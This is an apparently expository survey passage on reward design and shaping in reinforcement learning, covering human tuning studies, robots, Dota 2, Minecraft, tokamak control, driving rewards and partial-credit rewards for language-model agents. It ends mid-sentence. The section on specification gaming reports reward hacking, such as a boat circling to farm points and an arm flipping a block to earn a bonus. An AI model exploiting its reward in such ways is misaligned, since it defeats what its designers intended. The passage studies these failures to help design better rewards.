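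Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, asking them to choose the better of two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% when they also saw each reward's score. When selecting the rewards, the researchers had favoured ones that rated states one moment at a time, which may have made choosing without the score harder than usual.

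### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight quantities, including changes in distance and tilt, engine use, crashes and safe landings. All the participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the return that their current weights gave each clip. Only six of them also saw the alignment score.

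The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad.

| Group | Success rate for each participant's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the score | 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17%, 0% | 63% |
| Without the score | 99%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042) only on a one-sided test, which assumes that the score can only help. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. With groups this small, a single participant can change the result a great deal. If one more person without the score had written a perfect reward, that group's average would have been 40%.

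The individual results suggest that the alignment score can detect weights with the wrong sign, but it predicted success poorly among the other rewards. Three participants gave a weight the wrong sign, so two of their rewards encouraged the lander to move away from the pad and one encouraged it to crash. Those rewards had the three lowest scores, between 0.24 and 0.42, and none of them produced a successful landing. Among the other eight rewards, one with a score of 0.62 succeeded every time, while one with a score of 0.68 never did.

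One participant rewarded only safe landings, and agents trained on that reward reached the pad 17% of the time. Unlike in Hungry Thirsty, a sparse reward was not enough here, so participants had good reason to add other rewards. Tuning was also slow. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, although those who had it reported a lower mental workload.

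### Asking people to compare instead of calculate

Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights. The expert had compared 148 pairs of landings, and the program searched for weights that matched as many of those preferences as possible. Over ten runs, the resulting rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time on average, about the same as the rewards that participants had tuned with the score. The reward supplied with the game succeeded every time, so better weights existed than either method found. People had also already chosen the eight quantities that the program weighted.

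*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposes a procedure that also covers that choice. The designer first lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so the designer replaces them with trip duration. This discourages designers from rewarding the means instead of the end.

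The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram of which measures affect which others and assigns each one a cost. An algorithm then picks the lowest-cost set that accounts for all the measures that matter, treating a cause as a substitute for its effects.

Finally, a program finds the weights by asking someone to choose between imaginary outcomes, such as a 30-minute trip that costs $10 and a 40-minute trip that costs $5. The answer shows whether ten minutes are worth more than $5 to that person, which rules out some possible weights. The program tries to choose each new question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining weights, so the number of questions grows slowly as the required precision increases.

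Shi and Knox prove results about the last two steps but have not tested the procedure on people. The procedure assumes that people can answer such questions reliably. One wrong answer could permanently rule out the right weights, because later answers only narrow the set of weights that remain.

### Students with 45 minutes

Writing a useful added reward can also be easy. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) asked 51 people to speed up a learner. Three were experts, and the other 48 were computer science students with little practical experience of reinforcement learning.

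In the largest experiment, 32 students each tried three ways of helping a learner and had 45 minutes for each. They wrote an added reward, grouped states that the learner should treat as the same, and wrote a rule for how similar two situations are, so that the learner could apply what it learned in one to the other. Half the students worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase their prey around a 20-by-20 grid, and half on a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros*. The table shows how many students made the learner perform better than it did without help, either during training or at the end.

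| Kind of help | Pursuit | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | 15 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Rule for similar situations | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Grouped states | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In Pursuit, 14 of the 16 students based their added reward on a predator moving towards the prey. With the students' added rewards, the predators took an average of 45 turns to make a catch during training, compared with 144 for the unassisted learner. But when help of any kind failed in this game, it made the learner between 4 and 120 times worse.

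Mario has no such simple measure of progress. The goal is to the right, but a player who only runs right will hit enemies and fall into gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the poor results mainly on the time limit, especially as each test took up to half a minute, compared with a few seconds in Pursuit. An expert with no time limit spent about two hours on an added reward for Mario that favoured moving right and avoiding enemies and obstacles, and it worked.

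However, that expert reported that the first or second attempt was the best and later ones were worse. The expert who worked on Pursuit tried about a dozen added rewards and also found the first one best. This suggests that experience mattered as well as time, but the conclusion is uncertain because each game had only one expert and the expert's Mario agents trained for much longer.

The Pursuit expert added a reward of $10^{-22}$ for a step towards the prey and $-10^{-22}$ for any other move, compared with 1 for a catch. A reward this small can do little except break ties between actions that otherwise look equally good. That may be enough to help early in training, when nearly all actions look the same, and it could hardly lead the learner away from catching the prey.

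### Subgoals chosen by volunteers

In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked people for subgoals instead of numbers. Ten volunteers, half of them computer science students, each marked two subgoals on a map of a four-room building and two on a pinball table with obstacles. Five other volunteers, none of them computer scientists, described in words how they would teach a robot arm to pick up an object and move it.

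The researchers turned the subgoals into a potential function that rose by a fixed amount each time the learner reached the next subgoal. They compared this with random subgoals and with no subgoals. The table shows how much training the learner needed to reach a set standard in each task, measured in episodes for the first two tasks and in longer rounds of training for the robot arm.

| Source of subgoals | Four rooms | Pinball | Robot arm |
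|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 36 | 64 | 75 |
| Random | 38 | 72 | 175 |
| None | 54 | 101 | 110 |

In the first two tasks, the volunteers' subgoals were barely better than random ones. Okudo and Yamada attribute this to the number of places that lie on a best route to the goal. About 65% of the random subgoals were on such a route in the four-room building, and about 20% on the pinball table. None were for the robot arm, and there random subgoals made learning slower than no subgoals. Human knowledge mattered most where a random subgoal was unlikely to lie on a best route. Even there, the advantage of the volunteers' subgoals over no subgoals was not statistically significant, because each method had only ten runs.

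The way the researchers used the subgoals mattered more than who chose them. They tried a simpler potential function that was high only while the learner was at a subgoal. In the four-room building, the learner needed 376 episodes with this function, about ten times as many as with the original version. The learner loses the added reward as soon as it leaves a subgoal, which discourages it from moving on.

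### Are subgoals easier than numbers?

None of these studies asked the same people to name subgoals and set reward values for the same task, so we can only compare the two indirectly. People seem to agree more about subgoals than about reward values. All five volunteers gave the robot arm the same two subgoals, reaching a position from which it could grasp the object and then grasping it. The practitioners who tuned the rewards for Lunar Lander agreed much less. Even among those who correctly rewarded the lander for approaching the pad, the ratio of the weight on distance to the weight on a safe landing varied by a factor of 1,000.

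But the volunteers had an easier job, because Okudo and Yamada chose the numbers for them. They tested several values for how much the potential function should rise at each subgoal. In both the four-room building and the pinball task, the best value was one hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. A value 100 times larger could make learning worse in the four-room building. For the robot arm, Okudo and Yamada also had to turn the volunteers' descriptions into conditions on the robot's 25 measurements.

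The researchers also put the volunteers' subgoals into a potential function, so a badly chosen subgoal could slow the learner but could not change the best policy. The participants in Hungry Thirsty had no such protection, but the numbers they chose could have been used in the same way. Suppose the participant who wrote Reward A had kept the simple reward and used 0.5 as the potential for not being thirsty. The agent would have gained about 0.5 by drinking and lost it on becoming thirsty again, so staying at the water would have earned nothing.

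The results also depend on what people have to express in numbers. Students did well in Pursuit, where they only had to indicate which direction was progress. People did much worse in Hungry Thirsty and Lunar Lander, where they had to weigh several things against each other and predict how the rewards would add up. Listing subgoals avoids most of that weighing, but a list cannot express a trade-off such as how much extra fuel to use for a gentler landing. For trade-offs, comparing whole attempts looks more promising than either method, although the evidence comes mainly from one expert's judgements of one game.

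Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines, which let an expert write the stages of a task as a diagram, might help people write correct rewards, but they did not test this in their study.

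## Reports from robots, vehicles and games

Teams that build robots and game-playing programs can spend months on a reward, unlike the participants in these studies, and the result has to work at full scale. Their reports show whether the whole design succeeded but seldom which part was responsible, because training again without the expert's contribution can take as many resources as the first run. We can therefore learn more about expert help from a modest system trained both with and without it than from a famous system that lacks this comparison.

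### Early robots

Robot builders split tasks and added rewards before anyone had proved when this was safe. In the early 1990s, Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell built OBELIX, a robot that learned to push boxes. They divided the task into finding a box, pushing it and getting free when stuck, and gave each part its own reward. The robot learned faster this way than with a single learner for the whole task. But they also decided when each part should take control, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the split.

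In 1994 Maja Matarić trained a group of robots to collect pucks and carry them home. The robots learned least from a single reward for delivering a puck. They learned more with rewards for events along the way, such as picking up a puck, and most when they were also rewarded for progress, such as getting closer to home while carrying one.

Minoru Asada and colleagues (1996) taught a robot with a camera to shoot a ball into a goal by giving it tasks of increasing difficulty. They started the robot close to the goal and moved the starting point further away as it improved. They argued that this reduces the learning time from exponential to almost linear in the size of the state space, much as starting near the end did for the lock.

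### Twenty-one rewards for Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the learner. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program trained by reinforcement learning, beat the world champions.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 results that earn or lose reward. Winning earns 5, destroying a barracks earns 6, destroying a tower earns between 2.25 and 4.5, and gaining a unit of gold earns 0.006. A hero (one player's character) loses 1 for dying. The team set these rewards at the start of the project, using its own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

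Every reward except the one for winning or losing is multiplied by 0.6 every ten minutes. The reward for a barracks is nominally larger than the reward for winning the game, but after 30 minutes it has fallen to about 1.3. Berner and colleagues reduced the rewards over time because heroes grow stronger and collect far more reward late in the game, so the learner would otherwise have neglected the early stages. The program also subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, neither gains reward from it, so the learner can't build up reward through a long, peaceful game.

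The designers gave killing an enemy hero a penalty of 0.6 because the kill already brings in so much gold and experience, both of which earn reward, that they wanted to reduce the total. They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero that loses its gold keeps the reward for having collected it, whereas under a potential function it would lose that reward.

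In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues also trained a learner on wins and losses alone. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The learner needed far more experience than one with the full reward, and it played worse early in the game.

The two learners also had different time horizons, about an hour for the one trained on wins and three minutes for the other. With the shorter horizon, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its value, so a learner rewarded only for winning could hardly have used that horizon.

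The learner therefore needed much less experience with the added rewards, but it could make progress without them. One likely reason is that it trained mostly against itself, so one side won every game. At the lock, by contrast, a learner may take two million actions before it gets its first reward. The test stopped far below champion level, so it doesn't show whether rewards for winning alone would have been enough to reach that level.

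The program also had expert help outside the reward, from hand-written scripts that controlled which items it bought and which abilities it improved. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, without fully testing the alternatives.

A similar reward can easily favour the wrong behaviour. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) notes that agents can earn more from activities such as producing units than from winning. Its agents, which play a simpler strategy game, receive 10 for winning and 4 for each combat unit they produce, so three units are worth more than a win.

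### Twelve milestones in Minecraft

An experienced player of the video game Minecraft needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and eventually make an iron pickaxe that can mine diamonds. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report that their program, Dreamer, was to their knowledge the first to find a diamond from scratch without human examples or a curriculum. Dreamer found one within 100 million steps in every training run.

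Dreamer did have an expert's list of subgoals. It received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond, but only the first time it obtained that item in an episode. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the learner's input also includes the largest number of each item it has held so far. This input shows which rewards it has already collected, the same safeguard that the lock's checkpoints needed.

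The learner's reward also rose or fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it gained or lost, but Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether this helped. They also sped up block breaking, because it normally requires holding a button down for hundreds of steps, which a learner that acts partly at random would almost never do.

Three other algorithms trained on the same task with the same rewards. Some got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The milestone rewards were therefore not sufficient, and the difference came from Dreamer's learning method, which builds a model of the game and practises inside it. The reports include no run rewarded only for the diamond, so we can't tell from them how much the milestones contributed.

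Dreamer found diamonds during training, but not reliably. In the preprint, it obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The later Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), still uses expert subgoals, but as a sequence of prompts that guides the agent through intermediate tasks on the way to the diamond.

### A stricter reward for controlling plasma

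A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, for research on nuclear fusion. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained controllers in simulation, then ran them on a real tokamak in Lausanne. Each controller sets the voltages of 19 magnetic circuits 10,000 times a second.

The reward converts each error, such as the distance between the plasma's actual and intended shape, into a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores, and can give the worst one the most weight. Tracey and colleagues call their changes "reward shaping", but they made the existing reward stricter rather than adding a reward for partial progress. The stricter version gives the full score only when the error is zero, and the score falls to 0.1 at half the error that previously produced that score.

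On a simple task, where the plasma only had to keep its starting shape, the strict reward cut the average shape error in simulation from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. A reward that became strict gradually gave no significant improvement. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the learner's value estimates could not adjust fast enough to the changing reward.

In a harder task, the controller had to create two X-points (places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma drops to zero) and bring them together. The table gives average errors over five training runs in simulation.

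| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Original reward, trained for longer | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Original reward, then the strict one | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Strict reward from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 |

The strict reward failed when used from the start because a learner that misplaced the second X-point earned almost nothing and had little indication of how to improve. It worked well once the learner could do the task roughly. Extra training alone accounts for only a third of the improvement in X-point error (second row).

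On the simple task in simulation, the controller trained on the strict reward had half the shape error of an updated controller trained on the original reward. In the real tokamak, the strict-reward controller had the larger error, 0.86 cm against 0.70 cm, although this comparison uses only one experiment with each controller. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the strict-reward controller may have performed worse under those conditions.

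On the harder task, the X-point error in the tokamak was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment. The new controller also benefited from other improvements to the training system, so the stricter reward may not explain the whole reduction. The controller lost the plasma after 0.58 seconds.

Tracey and colleagues also reduced the training time by starting some episodes partway through a task. In another task, the learner had to stretch the plasma, move it, and then create an X-point. It soon mastered the early stages but took days to discover the last one, partly because every attempt had to go through the earlier stages first. When they split the task into three parts and started some copies of the simulator at each part, the learner scored 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

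The saving is the same as with the lock, when the learner could start at step 15. The program that constructed the starting states ignored some electrical currents, so one part might not begin exactly where the previous one ended. Some copies of the simulator therefore always ran the full task. The resulting controller worked on the real machine with no noticeable faults.

### How many rewards does a walking robot need?

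Designers of humanoid robots often use more than 20 reward terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a long list of four rewards and 12 penalties, with weights that range in size from 0.000025 to 10.

Seo and colleagues added a reward term only if they found it necessary, and ended up with fewer than ten. The robot earns reward for moving and turning at the commanded speed, lifting its feet to the right height and not falling. It loses reward for leaning, extreme joint positions, crossed or badly angled feet, and jerky movements. The penalties start small, which makes it easier to explore early in training, and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer.

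With this reward, two kinds of humanoid learned to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the policies also ran on real robots. Much of the speed came from the learning algorithm, because a standard algorithm was considerably slower with the same reward. The main experiments vary the algorithm and its settings but do not remove the reward terms one by one, so some of the remaining terms may also be unnecessary.

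*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) trains a policy for the lower body with only four reward terms, which cover speed, turning, the force in the joints and unwanted rocking. But the policy's inputs include the phase of the walking cycle, so the designers may have put some of their knowledge of walking into the inputs instead of the reward.

*RuN* (2025) trains a humanoid to follow commands while imitating natural movement, and tests the effect of removing three rewards one at a time: those for matching joint positions, matching joint speeds and completing the task. Without the task reward, the robot imitated the movements clearly better but failed at the task. The imitation rewards were competing with the real goal, as the large posture rewards did for Jeon and colleagues' simulated runner.

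### The boat and the Lego arm

A DeepMind blog post on "specification gaming", the company's term for reward hacking, describes two well-known failures that came from rewards that seemed reasonable. In the first, an agent controlling a boat in the racing game CoastRunners was meant to finish the race quickly. It earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

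The simulated bicycle from 1998 circled for a similar reason. If the boat had earned the reward for each block only once, as Dreamer did for each item, going back would have earned it no further reward.

In the second failure, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to the post, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. One of its authors later clarified that the arm earned a fixed bonus once that face was more than 3 cm up. The arm could have earned the bonus by lifting the block, but it flipped the block over instead, which was easier and left the bottom face on top.

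The designers used the height of one face as a test for lifting. The test was too loose, like the MAXQ subtask that counted as finished at any intersection, and the arm could exploit it without a loop. Requiring the top face to be above the bottom face would have ruled out the flip.

DeepMind points out that a better algorithm can make such mistakes more serious. A weak learner may never find an intricate way to exploit a reward, so its behavior may end up closer to what the designer wanted. A reward that worked safely with one learner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

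### Rewards for self-driving cars

Individual cases can't show how common flawed rewards are. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) came closest to a systematic sample in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, published in a journal in 2023. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. The table lists their eight checks for a reward and what they found.

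| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank whole trips as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
| Can the learner exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one car kept to the centre of the track at the expense of its route |
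| Does it leave out something important, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Does the paper describe the problem fully? | No in 9 of 10 papers |

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the numbers behind some of these rewards. In one reward function, by Min and colleagues, the car earns up to 1 per time step for speed and loses 10 for a collision. Driving at top speed for eleven steps and then crashing therefore earns more than staying parked, which earns nothing.

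A reward by Isele and colleagues passes the test of ranking a crash below staying parked. The car earns 1 for reaching its destination, loses 10 for a collision, and receives a small penalty for each step. If we ignore the step penalty, ten successful trips and one crash add up to zero, the same as never driving. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven.

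Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

A designer might keep the penalty for crashing small because a learner crashes often early in training, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can instead start with a small penalty and raise it to the realistic level as the car improves, or begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. The first option may not always help, since a reward that gradually became stricter did not help with the tokamak.

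Rewards for particular ways of driving, such as a penalty for changing lanes or a reward for staying in the centre of the lane, can favour the wrong action when a pedestrian steps into the road. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used such rewards, and none separated them from the true objective or discussed whether they changed the best policy.

Applying the checks also takes judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but it considers some of the checks impractical to do by hand. Someone can compare the rewards for crashing and for staying parked in a few minutes, but it is much harder to work out whether a reward encourages any undesirable behaviour across all possible traffic.

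### What gets published

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, and they suggest this is because the designers had already removed them. Most practitioners tune a reward by trial and error, so they will notice a car that drives in circles and change the reward before publishing. Their papers then present only the final reward. Readers don't learn how many earlier versions failed, so hand-written rewards look easier to get right than they are.

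Failures such as the boat and the Lego arm reach the public because they are easy to understand and make good videos, while a reward that only slows learning by a third is hardly worth an article. DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming when it published its post, but nobody counted the projects without it. The list shows many ways a reward can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

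The driving review avoids part of this problem because it chose papers by subject and venue, regardless of whether their rewards had failed. It still covers only published work, in a field where a crash in simulation does no damage. It also examined the rewards more than the behaviour they produced, so a car trained with a reward that scores crashing above parking may still have seldom crashed.

Researchers could make their reports more informative with little effort. Like Booth and colleagues, Knox recommends keeping the true objective separate from any added reward. Knox also suggests plotting the return with and without the added reward during training. If the return with the added reward keeps rising while the true return falls, the learner is exploiting the added reward. Knox and colleagues studied in detail eight driving papers with added rewards, and only three of them reported any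 return.

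## Training language models with partial credit and named subtasks

A language model learning to use software or fix bugs can face the same difficulty as the learner at the lock. The model may take dozens of actions before a program checks the result, and on a hard task almost every attempt fails. Researchers have responded with rewards for partial progress, lists of subtasks and easier practice tasks. Much of the detailed evidence dates from 2026.

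### When every attempt fails

Many of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares their rewards. If attempt $i$ earns $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}.$$

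Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt out of eight succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38, whether it nearly succeeded or did nothing useful. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

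Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the share of groups with no success is

$$(1-p)^G.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 66% at $p = 0.05$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. Doubling the group to 16 attempts lowers the chance at $p = 0.05$ only to 44%. Random choices would open the 20-step lock in only about one of every 131,000 groups of eight attempts.

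The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average success rate can understate the problem. A model that succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others also has an average success rate of 5%, but it learns nothing from about 90% of its groups. Larger groups hardly help, because the model never solves most of the tasks.

The trainer can discard the failed groups and try other tasks, but this takes extra computing time and removes the hardest tasks from training. Partial credit keeps those tasks by giving failed attempts different rewards. When every attempt in a group fails, though, the model learns only from the partial credit, and dividing by the standard deviation makes credits of 0.001 and 0.002 produce almost the same advantages as 0.1 and 0.2. An expert therefore can't make a bad reward harmless by keeping it small, as the expert on the Pursuit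 game could.

### Grading every step

Early work on partial credit for language models graded mathematical reasoning one step at a time. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared this with feedback on the final answer alone, using school mathematics problems. Both methods produced similar numbers of correct answers, and feedback on final answers needed less human labelling. But a model could reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and preventing this required feedback on the steps, from people or from a model trained to imitate them.

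Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems, and trained a model to predict them. They used the model's grades to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the grader was trained only on final answers. They did not use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is little evidence of how well step grades work as a reward.

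DeepSeek tried step-by-step grading while developing its reasoning model R1, but trained R1 without it. In its 2025 report, the company explained that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Automatic grading may not be accurate enough, and human grading is too slow for large-scale training. If the model learns to exploit a trained grader, developers also have to keep retraining the grader.

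These objections are weaker when a program can check partial results. Several of the 2026 projects therefore chose tasks where it can.

### Four rewards for travel planning

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. An easy request is a three-day trip for one person within $1,400. A hard one is a week in three Texan cities for two people, without flying and in rooms that allow smoking. A plan succeeds only if it follows every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and meets every demand in the request.

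People supplied the knowledge for the partial credit, because TravelPlanner's designers had written each rule as a separate check. A program applies the checks after another language model has converted the written plan into a standard format. Wu and colleagues used the results in four ways:

- The dense reward gives credit for the share of rules met, with more for satisfying all the commonsense rules, all the user's demands, or both.
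- The semi-sparse reward keeps only the credit for satisfying a whole category or both.
- The success-only reward gives 1 for a fully successful plan and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward is dense for the first two passes through the training requests, semi-sparse for the next two and success-only for the last.

They tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also gave the models seven sets of general-knowledge questions to answer with a Wikipedia search tool, to see whether training on travel had affected other skills. The table gives success rates on 1,000 travel requests and average accuracy on the questions, in per cent.

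| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

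In travel planning, the staged reward scored highest for the two smaller models and the dense reward scored highest for the largest, but the margins over second place were only 1.1, 1.7 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 requests, the choice of requests alone gives such a difference a standard error of about 2 points. The published tables give one figure per setting, with no error bars or results from repeated training runs. The clearest difference is for the largest model, where the staged reward scored 5.8 points below the dense one.

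The success-only reward never performed best, but it was never more than 3.3 points behind the best reward. The gap may have been this small partly because the models had already been trained on 1,198 successful plans written by a larger model. Before that training, they succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, so a success-only reward would have taught them almost nothing. After it, if all requests had been equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would have failed about 56% of the time for the smallest model and 17% for the largest.

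The choice of algorithm and the mixture of training tasks made more difference than the reward. With the semi-sparse reward, two algorithms that explore more than GRPO raised the smallest model's success rate from 30.1% to about 37%, higher than GRPO reached with any of the four rewards. The mixture of tasks had an even larger effect. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on easy, medium and hard requests together, but only 25.9% after training on hard requests alone. Both runs used the staged reward, so partial credit did not make up for the lack of easier tasks.

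The reward that worked best for travel planning was sometimes worse for other skills. The dense reward lowered the largest model's accuracy on the questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues argue that such a detailed reward fits the model too closely to travel planning. But the success-only reward also lowered its accuracy, to 38.7%, so the detail can't be the whole explanation. For the smallest model, the staged reward gave the best travel plans but the least improvement on the questions.

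### Progress towards a known solution

TravelPlanner gives credit only for the finished plan. Hu and colleagues wanted to measure progress while the model was still working, so they built each task backwards from its solution. A program generates a complete and correct set of records, such as a shop's customers, products and sales. It writes them to files, then damages the files and keeps a log of the damage. The model has to repair the files, and the program can compare the model's work with the hidden original after every turn.

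Hu and colleagues produced 1,170 tasks using programs that generate and grade them. AI coding agents helped write the programs, and the researchers reviewed each specification. No language model sets the reward during training.

Each task has several weighted stages, some of which depend on others. A stage can't earn more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so correct sales totals built on a wrong sales table earn nothing. The overall progress score, Φ, runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model damages work it has already finished. The total reward for an attempt is

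$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.25\,\Phi_{\text{final}} & \text{if it succeeds} \\ 0.25\,\Phi_{\text{final}} & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

At each turn, the model receives the progress part as the change in its score since the previous turn. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the standard form sets the final score to zero, which would leave a group of failed attempts tied again. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final score and deliberately give up policy invariance.

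Any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one, but a policy that succeeds less often can earn a higher average reward. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and completes 90% of the task when it fails, while another succeeds 20% of the time and makes no progress when it fails. The first earns 0.33 on average and the second 0.25. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

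They also checked whether the score could distinguish between failed attempts in practice. Two models, one trained and one untrained, made 192 attempts at versions of the shop task, in 24 groups of eight. No attempt earned the reward for success, so GRPO with a success-only reward would have learned nothing from any group. The progress scores, however, differed within every group. One attempt had repaired all the records but never submitted them.

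The main comparison with a success-only reward used a 9-billion-parameter model and 18 long test tasks in computing and mathematics. The model attempted each task five times, and a program graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Average grade | Average of best grades | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | |
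| Success only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Success plus the progress score at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Success plus the change in the progress score | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 | 9.0 |

Rewarding only success left the model no better than before. It also took almost twice as much computing per step, probably because the trainer kept replacing failed groups. Partial credit raised the average grade, but the model solved only one more task, and every run used the same random seed. The evidence that partial credit reduces the computing needed for training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps the model solve more tasks.

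In the third row, the model received reward for being in a good state instead of for improving it. More attempts then reached the length limit before the model submitted, because it could keep receiving credit for work it had already done.

Hu and colleagues designed the training tasks to cover the same fields as the test. For example, both the training tasks and the test include repairing a shop's records and cutting a cloud-computing bill, but no sequence of eight words appears in both sets of task descriptions. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the training did not target, training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 4% to 10%. A 320-billion-parameter model improved from 29% to 37%, but it did no better than before training when allowed five attempts per task. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made this larger model more reliable at tasks it could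 already solve.

### Dividing one reward among subtasks

Two attempts can earn the same reward for different reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe two simulated science experiments that both earn 0.4. In one, the model fails to collect all the equipment, and in the other, it collects the equipment but misinterprets the result. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage and applies it to every action, including the ones that went well.

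Their solution is to name the subtasks. The researchers wrote a list for each kind of task and gave each subtask a fixed weight. After an attempt, the model that is being trained grades itself from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the turn that decided how it went. If the whole attempt earned $R$ and subtask $k$ received grade $g_k$, that subtask's share is

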